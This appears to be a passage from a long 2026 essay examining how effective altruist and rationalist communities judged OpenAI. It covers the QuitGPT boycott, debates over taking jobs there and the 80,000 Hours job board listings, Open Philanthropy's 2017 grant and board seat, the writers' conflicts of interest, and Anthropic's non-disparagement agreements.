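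The organisers set out their demands in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps technology workers disclose information. They wanted OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's political funds, and the company to refuse to let anyone use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The organisers said they were not against AI. None of their demands addressed Leike's or Kokotajlo's complaints, such as the lack of computing power for alignment research, so OpenAI could have met them all without becoming more careful with AGI.

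The number of customers OpenAI lost is unclear. MediaPost, citing the campaign's website, reported that 2.5 million people had taken action, 1.5 million of them by cancelling paid subscriptions. Common Dreams described the 1.5 million as people who had either cancelled or stopped using ChatGPT. In the Psst.org interview, the organisers claimed 4.5 million participants but said they had directly caused only about 200,000 cancellations. The lower figure is more believable because the website counted anyone who ticked any of several boxes, only one of which said they had cancelled.

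The organisers also estimated that these cancellations had cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, or $7,500 per subscriber. At $20 a month per subscription, that assumes the company lost about $31 in value for each dollar of lost yearly revenue. Nobody could observe such a fall, because OpenAI had no publicly traded shares. It was still considering a listing in June, when *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) described the campaign. There is better evidence that some people switched chatbots, since MediaPost noted that Anthropic's app rose from 131st place in Apple's App Store at the end of January to first. But Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon was widely reported and might have had much the same effect without a boycott.

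Effective altruists gave the QuitGPT boycott campaign a mixed reception. *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT* (NickLaing, February 2026) shared an appeal by the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, who had compared the campaign to the Montgomery bus boycott. Bregman argued that successful boycotts pick one vulnerable target. He considered OpenAI vulnerable because it was losing market share, spent $3 for every $1 it earned, and had rivals that customers could switch to in seconds. NickLaing observed that effective altruists seemed "a bit allergic" to boycotts, but thought even a 5% chance of damaging or reforming OpenAI might justify some effort. He disclosed that his organisation used free credits from OpenAI.

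MichaelDickens replied that Bregman had offered only one historical example and no evidence that it had caused the end of segregation. NickLaing then changed "strong" to "decent" in his title. MichaelDickens still thought that reducing OpenAI's revenue was good for the world. David_R supported the boycott but thought it needlessly partisan to open by attacking a donation to Trump's side. titotal answered that people need a strong motive to keep up a boycott, and that an appeal designed to avoid offending anyone would not provide one.

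titotal was probably right about the numbers. No boycott over exit agreements or computing power came close to QuitGPT's size. But a company can only learn from a boycott what the boycotters are angry about, and most of the people who left ChatGPT in 2026 were not telling OpenAI to change its approach to AGI. The organisers themselves moved further into electoral politics. In QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, they asked politicians to reject money from Leading the Future, a fund backed by Brockman that opposes AI regulation.

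In September the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a boycott of all generative AI because of its danger. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) argued that the leading companies were knowingly doing something irreversible and dangerous without public consent. He quoted Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. The boycott would include the Claude subscriptions to which many of OpenAI's earlier critics had switched.

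### Refusing the job

About a week after setting out his case against OpenAI, Mowshowitz considered whether anyone should work there. He argued that applicants should assume they would sign the exit papers when the time came, as everybody before Kokotajlo had. He was answering the best argument for joining, which was that Kokotajlo had exposed the papers and still kept his equity.

He expected the workplace to change people gradually. Colleagues would smile when a newcomer went along with them and disapprove when they spoiled the mood. The newcomer would decide to play along for now, to keep their influence over decisions, and would never find the right moment to stop. The company would use even nominal safety work to make its products more capable, and would use the researcher's presence to improve its reputation and attract recruits. Equity would give the company leverage over the researcher.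 He pointed out that anyone who could get a job at OpenAI could get plenty of others, and he advised current staff to consider leaving, to demand changes, and to ask what information the public might need.

These arguments vary in strength. Within weeks, OpenAI weakened the argument about equity by giving former staff equal access to share sales, although a large holding still gives its owner a reason to hope the company does well. The argument about capabilities is sound, since safety researchers' techniques had already helped make chatbots useful. But it can't settle the matter for every safety job, because whether such work does more good than harm depends on the research. The warning about social pressure applies most widely, and people under that pressure find it hard to notice.

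One LessWrong commenter agreed that working at OpenAI would certainly change a worried safety researcher's views, but argued against refusing jobs there. The commenter worried about evaporative cooling, in which a group's most concerned members leave and those who remain are, on average, less concerned. If a worried researcher turns down a safety job at OpenAI, it goes to the next candidate, who is probably a little less skilled and less worried. The researcher then looks for funding to work on safety elsewhere, and if that money is scarce, either the researcher or somebody else goes without. OpenAI ends up with a less worried employee, and one fewer worried person works on safety anywhere. The commenter thought the researcher would also influence colleagues and, on balance, make the company more cautious. The commenter also suspected that people who refused such jobs were partly protecting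 their reputation among other rationalists.

This argument depends heavily on money being the main constraint. If safety organisations outside the companies need good people more than funding, as the person who doubted small donations believed, a researcher who refuses OpenAI adds to the outside field without displacing anyone. The claim about influence is also weak when applied to OpenAI. Sutskever and Leike had far more standing than any new recruit, but they could not get their team the chips it expected. Perhaps a lone researcher who persuades colleagues over lunch does better than a team that competes with them for resources, but the commenter offered no example.

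80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation with roots in effective altruism and a widely used job board, gives a more careful answer to the question of who would take the job instead. Its *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially rewritten in August 2024) rejects the excuse that someone else would do harmful work anyway. It argues that a company probably expects the person it hires to do the job better than the runner-up. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that talent is scarce, so an extra willing worker means that more work gets done.

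That reasoning supports refusing some jobs at OpenAI and taking others. If the company has to hire a weaker engineer to build its next model, it moves more slowly, which is what McCluskey wanted, but a weaker security engineer makes that model easier to steal and everyone less safe. Refusing all work at OpenAI makes sense only for someone who thinks that its safety jobs are mostly fake, that they mainly serve the company's reputation, or that working there will corrupt whoever takes them.

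### The 80,000 Hours job board

On 3 July 2024 Raymond Arnold, a longtime LessWrong writer who posts as Raemon, asked the organisation 80,000 Hours to stop listing OpenAI's vacancies (Raemon 2024, *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*). His main reasons were OpenAI's broken promise of computing power, its secret non-disparagement agreements, Toner's account of Altman's dishonesty towards the board, and the view of several former employees, stated publicly or to Arnold in private, that OpenAI's safety culture was not on track to handle AGI.

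Arnold thought a few people might do good at OpenAI if they understood its politics and could keep their own judgement, but that a job board was a poor way to find them. He thought words were no longer enough for the company to regain its standing, and he expected it to do the minimum if it announced another safety team. He wanted a signal that required sacrifice, such as Altman's departure, which would make him reconsider. He would also take some notice if Brockman, other senior leaders or new board members admitted what had gone wrong, held Altman accountable, and explained what evidence would make them change their plans for building larger models.

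Conor Barnes, who ran the job board, agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and said he had lost confidence that it would put safety first. About a month earlier, after the news reports, he had cut its listings to information security and direct safety work. He argued that even a reckless company wants to stop competitors from stealing its models, and that the world benefits if it succeeds. He thought safety researchers could still do important work there, even with little political power. Arnold disagreed only weakly about the security jobs and did not press the point.

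Arnold and Barnes disagreed more seriously about how to recognise a real safety job. Arnold guessed, with 60% confidence, that one listing for an alignment researcher was really for capabilities work with token attention to alignment. He asked what evidence would persuade Barnes to remove it. Barnes said he would reconsider a team if it published no relevant safety research for about a year, or if its stated goal became less focused on safety. He did not expect OpenAI's descriptions of its teams to be outright lies. Arnold replied that the company's written promises had already proved unreliable, and that its managers might also be deceiving themselves.

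Barnes deserves credit for naming tests that a job listing could fail, but they would not have caught the problem with Superalignment. The team's stated goal was about safety until OpenAI disbanded it, but the team lacked the resources and standing to pursue that goal, and an outsider cannot see that from a job listing.

The other argument was over whether a listing was an endorsement. Barnes said the board did not endorse organisations and only pointed people to useful jobs or good experience. One defender argued that a harmful company can still have a job that the right person should take. Critics thought most users would still see a listing as a recommendation. The board described its vacancies as "handpicked", and a few months earlier an 80,000 Hours staff member had written that even a non-safety job at a leading lab could be the best career step for some readers.

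One commenter asked who would benefit from 80,000 Hours listing jobs at OpenAI, the most famous AI company in the world. The commenter argued that anyone who learned of the vacancies only from the job board was unlikely to make much difference to safety. Someone who already knew about them but was hesitating might take the listing as approval and apply, as critics feared. This is a good objection to using the board to spread news about jobs. It is less convincing for specialised vacancies, because a security engineer may know all about OpenAI but never have thought of protecting its models as a way to reduce the risk from AI.

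Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, proposed a warning that compared most work at OpenAI to joining a large tobacco company in the hope of making its products less harmful. Another commenter suggested splitting the job board into separate sections for organisations that 80,000 Hours trusted and jobs that might be useful despite the employer, but offered to reconsider if a survey showed that fewer than 10% of users took a listing as an endorsement. Such a survey would have tested the main point in dispute, but the two sides kept arguing about users' impressions without asking users. Barnes kept the listings and changed the disclaimers.

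80,000 Hours also became less enthusiastic in its advice about working at these companies. Koehler (2024), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, wrote that the team had decided in May to revise its guide because the previous year's events had made it more concerned about such work. The 2023 version listed as an advantage that "many roles" had a high potential to reduce risk, which the revised version changed to "some roles". The guide's overall answer is "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours advises readers to avoid jobs that mainly help a company succeed unless they trust its leaders enough to feel "awesome" about it. It advises those who do join to keep friends and savings outside the company, watch for attempts to move them into other work, and be ready to quit.

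By March 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board listed 30 vacancies at OpenAI, all in safety, policy or security. Arnold had not gotten what he asked for, but the note above the listings was blunter than anything Barnes had told him in 2024. In it, 80,000 Hours wrote that it did "not recommend almost any roles" at the company. It made an exception for safety and security roles because OpenAI might build AGI within a decade, and it invited anyone with an offer to ask for advice first.

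80,000 Hours has also begun to court people who already work at AI companies. Its *What should you do next?* tells them that their influence may soon disappear and offers them career advice. Its examples of people who have used that influence well include Kokotajlo, who left to forecast the course of AI, and Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute. Both did their best-known work after leaving OpenAI, though their years there may be part of the reason people listened to them.

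## The communities' own stake in the people who left

Many of the people who judged OpenAI in 2024 had funded it, encouraged others to work there, or had friends on both sides of the dispute. They had conflicts of interest because others relied on their judgement while they stood to gain or lose from the verdict. These conflicts existed before they reached any verdict, and do not by themselves show bias. To show bias, a critic would have to find particular judgements that a neutral observer would have made differently.

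Hardly anyone could have interpreted the departures without some tie of this kind. The people who knew most about OpenAI's safety staff were their friends, former colleagues and funders. Ignoring them all would have left only accounts by people who knew very little, so it is more useful to work out in which direction each interest would bias an account.

### A grant, a board seat and a marriage

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a large funder with roots in effective altruism. It mostly gives away the fortune of the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz. In March 2017 it recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other director. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected this partnership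 to do more good than the money, and wrote that OpenAI's leaders appeared "highly value-aligned with us".

Open Philanthropy had singled out OpenAI and DeepMind as the companies to be close to, largely because of its technical advisers' views. Two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships on the page announcing the grant. Five months later, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, it stopped publishing such disclosures by default and took down most of the old ones, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. The OpenAI disclosure is one of the few it left up.

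Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, objected that Open Philanthropy's grant gave OpenAI something other than money, which he thought was public backing as a serious AI safety venture. He called the arrangement "mutual validation". By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

People who backed the grant have an interest in believing that it did no harm, and outsiders can't easily check whether they're right. On the EA Forum, someone involved in the grant argued that OpenAI would otherwise have raised money sooner. A sceptic compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. On those numbers, $30 million alone buys a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough, but adding it to the $1 billion that OpenAI's first backers had said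 they might provide barely raises the chance. One commenter recalled an Open Philanthropy researcher saying that the board seat had led to good changes, but that she couldn't describe them because of confidentiality.

The Amodeis left OpenAI with several colleagues around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. Daniela Amodei, by then married to Karnofsky, became its president, and he joined the company in January 2025. In comments on the EA Forum, Karnofsky disclosed that his wife owned equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI, but he would not say how much. She had made a non-binding pledge to give 80% of her Anthropic equity to charity, and had pledged none of her OpenAI equity. Karnofsky objected to people who inferred his opinion on specific questions from his marriage, and said they had been wrong more than once, but he did not deny that the conflict of interest might affect his views.

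Other ties were less personal. Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, as did Jaan Tallinn, another major funder of AI safety work. The head of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on the trust that chooses some of Anthropic's directors. In 2023, 80,000 Hours told readers that a leading AI lab was a good place to gain skills, credentials and connections.

### Which way the interests push

Friendship with the people who left would incline a reader to treat their resignations as principled and their silence as forced, and to ask fewer awkward questions. In the reactions that Mowshowitz collected in May 2024, the journalist Timothy Lee, who did not worry about existential risk, was the one who raised the possibility that Altman had thought the Superalignment team badly managed. Friendship may distort judgement more than money does. In a later LessWrong discussion of whether Anthropic's safety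 staff should accept equity, one participant recalled the argument that having all one's friends and colleagues believe something is probably worse than owning shares. But many people also had friends who still worked at OpenAI, which would have made them more lenient towards the company.

People who had steered others towards OpenAI had a reason to think their advice was still sound. One EA Forum reader argued that even if the company had "gone somewhat off the rails", it needed more safety-conscious staff. Another asked whether this meant that everyone who had just quit should have stayed, and was told "yes, maybe". Loyalty to the people who left conflicts here with loyalty to the old career advice. A story of betrayal resolves the conflict, because if OpenAI was trustworthy in 2017 and changed later, the advisers were right to send people and the staff were right to leave. Both groups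 therefore have a reason to favour that story, so it deserves more scrutiny than it usually got.

Anthropic gained from the departures. Leike joined it before the end of May and Schulman followed in August, so it employed two successive heads of alignment from its main rival. Anyone with shares, a job or close friends there would prefer to hear that OpenAI in particular had failed, rather than that no profit-maximising company could ever have handled such a risk responsibly. Connor Leahy, an AI safety campaigner whom Mowshowitz quoted, held the second view. When one EA Forum commenter suggested sending talented people to Anthropic, even into product teams, so that a safer lab would win the race, another replied, "That sounds like the way OpenAI got started."

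The 2023 board fight gave the communities another reason to think badly of Altman. Many people in the technology industry blamed effective altruists for his firing, and each new sign that he could not be trusted made the directors who had voted against him look wiser. The quarrel was older than the board fight. In *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, Willison quoted a press report about researchers who went to the board to try to push Altman out, failed, and left to form Anthropic. Ben Landau-Taylor, a critic of the safety camp, joked that its members cheered when they purged their rivals and complained when their rivals purged them. Mowshowitz answered that the people Landau-Taylor was mocking had said only that endangering humanity would be a good reason to fire a chief executive. Mowshowitz was right about the quotations, but the joke still describes a real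 temptation to judge a purge by which side carries it out.

Some interests favoured OpenAI. Former employees who still held its equity would lose money if the company's reputation collapsed, and Karnofsky's household had a stake on both sides. Nobody can measure how much these pressures affected what people wrote, but they make it unwise to count agreement among friends as several independent opinions.

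### The people who told the story

The communities' two main interpreters, Piper and Mowshowitz, had ties of their own. Piper's background in effective altruism was public knowledge. Vox's owner, Vox Media, signed a content deal with OpenAI at the end of May 2024, which would, if anything, encourage gentler coverage. Vox has since disclosed the deal in articles about OpenAI. Mowshowitz wrote in May that he was not under any non-disparagement clause. He also invited anyone with information to contact him or Piper, so both were collecting evidence as well as interpreting it. People unhappy with OpenAI had more reason to respond than people who were content there.

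Mowshowitz had not always been hostile to Altman. Just after the November 2023 firing, he wrote that Altman had said repeatedly that he took existential risk seriously, and that he "understands the stakes". Even in May 2024 he called Altman's first response to Leike about the most graceful thing he could have said, before dismissing the fuller reply as empty. By the time of *OpenAI #16*, he was calling the investigation of Altman that followed the firing "mostly fake". This record counts against the idea that he started with a grudge. We can't tell from it whether new evidence or the company he kept changed his mind, but he quotes his evidence at such length that readers can often judge for themselves.

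He also directed some of his criticism at his own side. He urged people to examine "our past mistakes", including the events that led to OpenAI's founding, and warned that anyone who had ever worked there might be bound by a secret non-disparagement agreement, naming Christiano and Dario Amodei. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* records Karnofsky's confirmation that he never signed one.

### Whether OpenAI used the effective altruists

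At the end of his appeal to 80,000 Hours over its job board, Arnold raised the possibility that OpenAI was an ordinary profit-maximising company that had co-opted effective altruism into being "a lukewarm ally it could exploit", and that the movement should have treated it more warily from the start. He was not sure this view was right, but thought the revelations of 2024 made it more likely.

The grant page supports part of this. A respected safety funder publicly vouched for the leaders of a young AI company, which must have reassured some recruits. But according to the same page, OpenAI first asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with the larger proposal and the board seat. The funder knowingly made that offer because it wanted influence over a company it expected to matter. Each side was trying to use the other, and OpenAI benefited more. That can happen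 without anyone planning it, and Arnold's hypothesis did not depend on a plan.

The comparison with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 amid a huge fraud, was harsher. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's biggest donors. *A tale of two Sams*, an EA Forum post, compared him with Altman and asked whether the movement should keep encouraging talented young people to join AI companies when so many quit in frustration. Mowshowitz quoted Naia, who had worked with Bankman-Fried in 2018 and warned people about him. She thought Altman's apology for the exit agreements resembled what she had seen then. Her experience gives her useful insight into how people excuse a charming founder, but it is not evidence that Altman committed fraud.

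In the job board discussion, Oliver Habryka argued that many people had trusted what effective altruists said about Bankman-Fried and had suffered enormous harm. He said that the movement, and 80,000 Hours above all, had in effect become a rating agency, and that a rating agency fails at its main job if it cannot publish bad ratings.

The person Habryka was debating largely accepted the comparison but objected to his bluntness, arguing that harsh public language can turn small disputes into large ones. A company might become hostile to applicants who came through a job board that had attacked it, and they might then have to hide where they had found the job. Habryka replied that applicants should hide nothing, and that 80,000 Hours should give its honest opinion and accept any retaliation.

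Habryka had the stronger argument in this exchange, because advice that omits the main danger is poor advice, however polite. His comparison to financial rating agencies is also uncomfortable, because those agencies are usually paid by the firms they rate, and critics have long blamed this for generous ratings. Karnofsky's account of FTX shows that money can also discourage criticism from people who take none of it. In 2018 he had heard complaints that Bankman-Fried misled people, though nothing close to what later emerged. He thought that if one of the field's two major funders had attacked the other without very strong evidence of misconduct, it would have looked strangely territorial.

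### The coming Anthropic money

The sums involved have since grown much larger. In February 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and its seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put those pledges at about $38 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had ever donated. Other employees also plan to give, and one explained on LessWrong that the company matches early employees' donations three to one on up to half their equity. An early employee with $10 million in shares could therefore give $5 million and direct another $15 million from Anthropic. In March 2026, Transformer expected the company to go public within the coming year, which would free more of this wealth for donation.

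Much of this money may go to nonprofits that test AI models, study AI's risks or propose rules, including groups that judge Anthropic. Anthropic's policy requires outside reviewers of its safety claims to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

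Anthropic employees would probably give to groups whose work they admire, such as those that evaluate models or do alignment research, and few would fund campaigners who want Anthropic to stop. Over time, the groups friendlier to the company would grow faster, even if nobody made threats and every donor and researcher were sincere. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, already accuses Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her because it serves Anthropic's interests.

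There are good replies to this. The pledges are not binding and may produce less money than people expect. Donors who rely on effective altruist advisers may give much of their money to causes unrelated to AI, such as malaria nets. New donors could also make the field less dependent on Coefficient Giving, which has itself asked for more funders to correct its blind spots. The existing arrangement was already hardly independent of Anthropic, because Moskovitz was an early investor in the company. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and severe critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that he trusted the employees to mostly honour their pledges, but doubted that paying one's own watchdogs would work without industry-wide accountability.

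Some groups have decided in advance which money to refuse. METR takes none from AI companies, their executives, or anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and says it has usually been stricter. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from the large labs. Several other safety nonprofits have published no policy on donations from lab employees. Transformer disclosed that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, and its publisher does not take donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

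An EA Forum writer worried about capture made predictions that could prove the fear wrong. If the fear is justified, the writer expects that within five years Anthropic shares will supply over 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits, and that groups recommending binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than the rest. The writer will concede if most of the money comes from outside the industry and the groups' findings lead to binding constraints on Anthropic. The test is rough, since radical groups may grow slowly for other reasons, but it is better than arguing about donors' motives.

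### Anthropic's own secret agreements

A fair test of bias is whether people who condemned OpenAI's exit agreement also objected when Anthropic did something similar. In mid-2024 Habryka wrote on LessWrong that he knew from private information that Anthropic had offered at least one employee significant money to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. He did not accuse Anthropic of threatening anyone's vested equity, but he thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad.

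Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, replied that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity. He said it had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and some contracts outside the United States, but had been removing them since 1 June, about two weeks after Piper's first report. Anyone who had signed was now free to say so, he wrote, and he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about this. Habryka called that "a straightforward lie", because the agreements he had seen plainly forbade people to mention the clause. A former employee confirmed that his own agreement had explicitly forbidden it, though he thought McCandlish might not have known. McCandlish then wrote that he was not denying that Anthropic had ever offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement.

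Others defended Anthropic. One commenter found both clauses in standard severance letters from an investor and a law firm, and reported an estimate from Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, that 70–80% of startups used a non-disparagement clause. A better argument was that an employee who refuses severance loses only a few weeks' or months' pay, far less than departing OpenAI employees had at stake. At least one person who left Anthropic in 2023 had never received such an offer.

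Anthropic deserves a milder verdict because it had less leverage, and Piper's statement that other leading labs had nothing like OpenAI's demand still holds if it refers to vested equity. But the secrecy was much the same, and Anthropic disclosed its agreements only after Habryka forced it to. Once his readers knew, they held Anthropic to a similar standard, pressing it hard on who had signed and why it had waited. They had not searched for the facts beforehand with the same determination as they had at OpenAI, and the many friendships between the communities and Anthropic may be part of the reason.

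### What a reader can check

Readers can check what Piper and Mowshowitz wrote about OpenAI's exit agreement against OpenAI's own statements. Altman admitted that the paperwork contained the threat to equity, and the company wrote to former staff to release them. The wording of the computing promise, the terms of the 2017 grant, and the fact that Karnofsky lived with two OpenAI researchers are also public. Habryka's claim about Anthropic began as a private assurance, but a cofounder's reply to it is now public.

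The claim that OpenAI broke its computing promise rests on anonymous sources, but the communities' ties matter less here because Fortune and TechCrunch did the reporting. Other claims depend much more on who is making them. Arnold relied partly on what former OpenAI employees had told him in private, and Mowshowitz relied partly on what he had heard about lawyers' habits by asking around. Outsiders have to take the benefits of Karnofsky's board seat almost entirely on trust, mostly from people who want the grant to have been a good idea.
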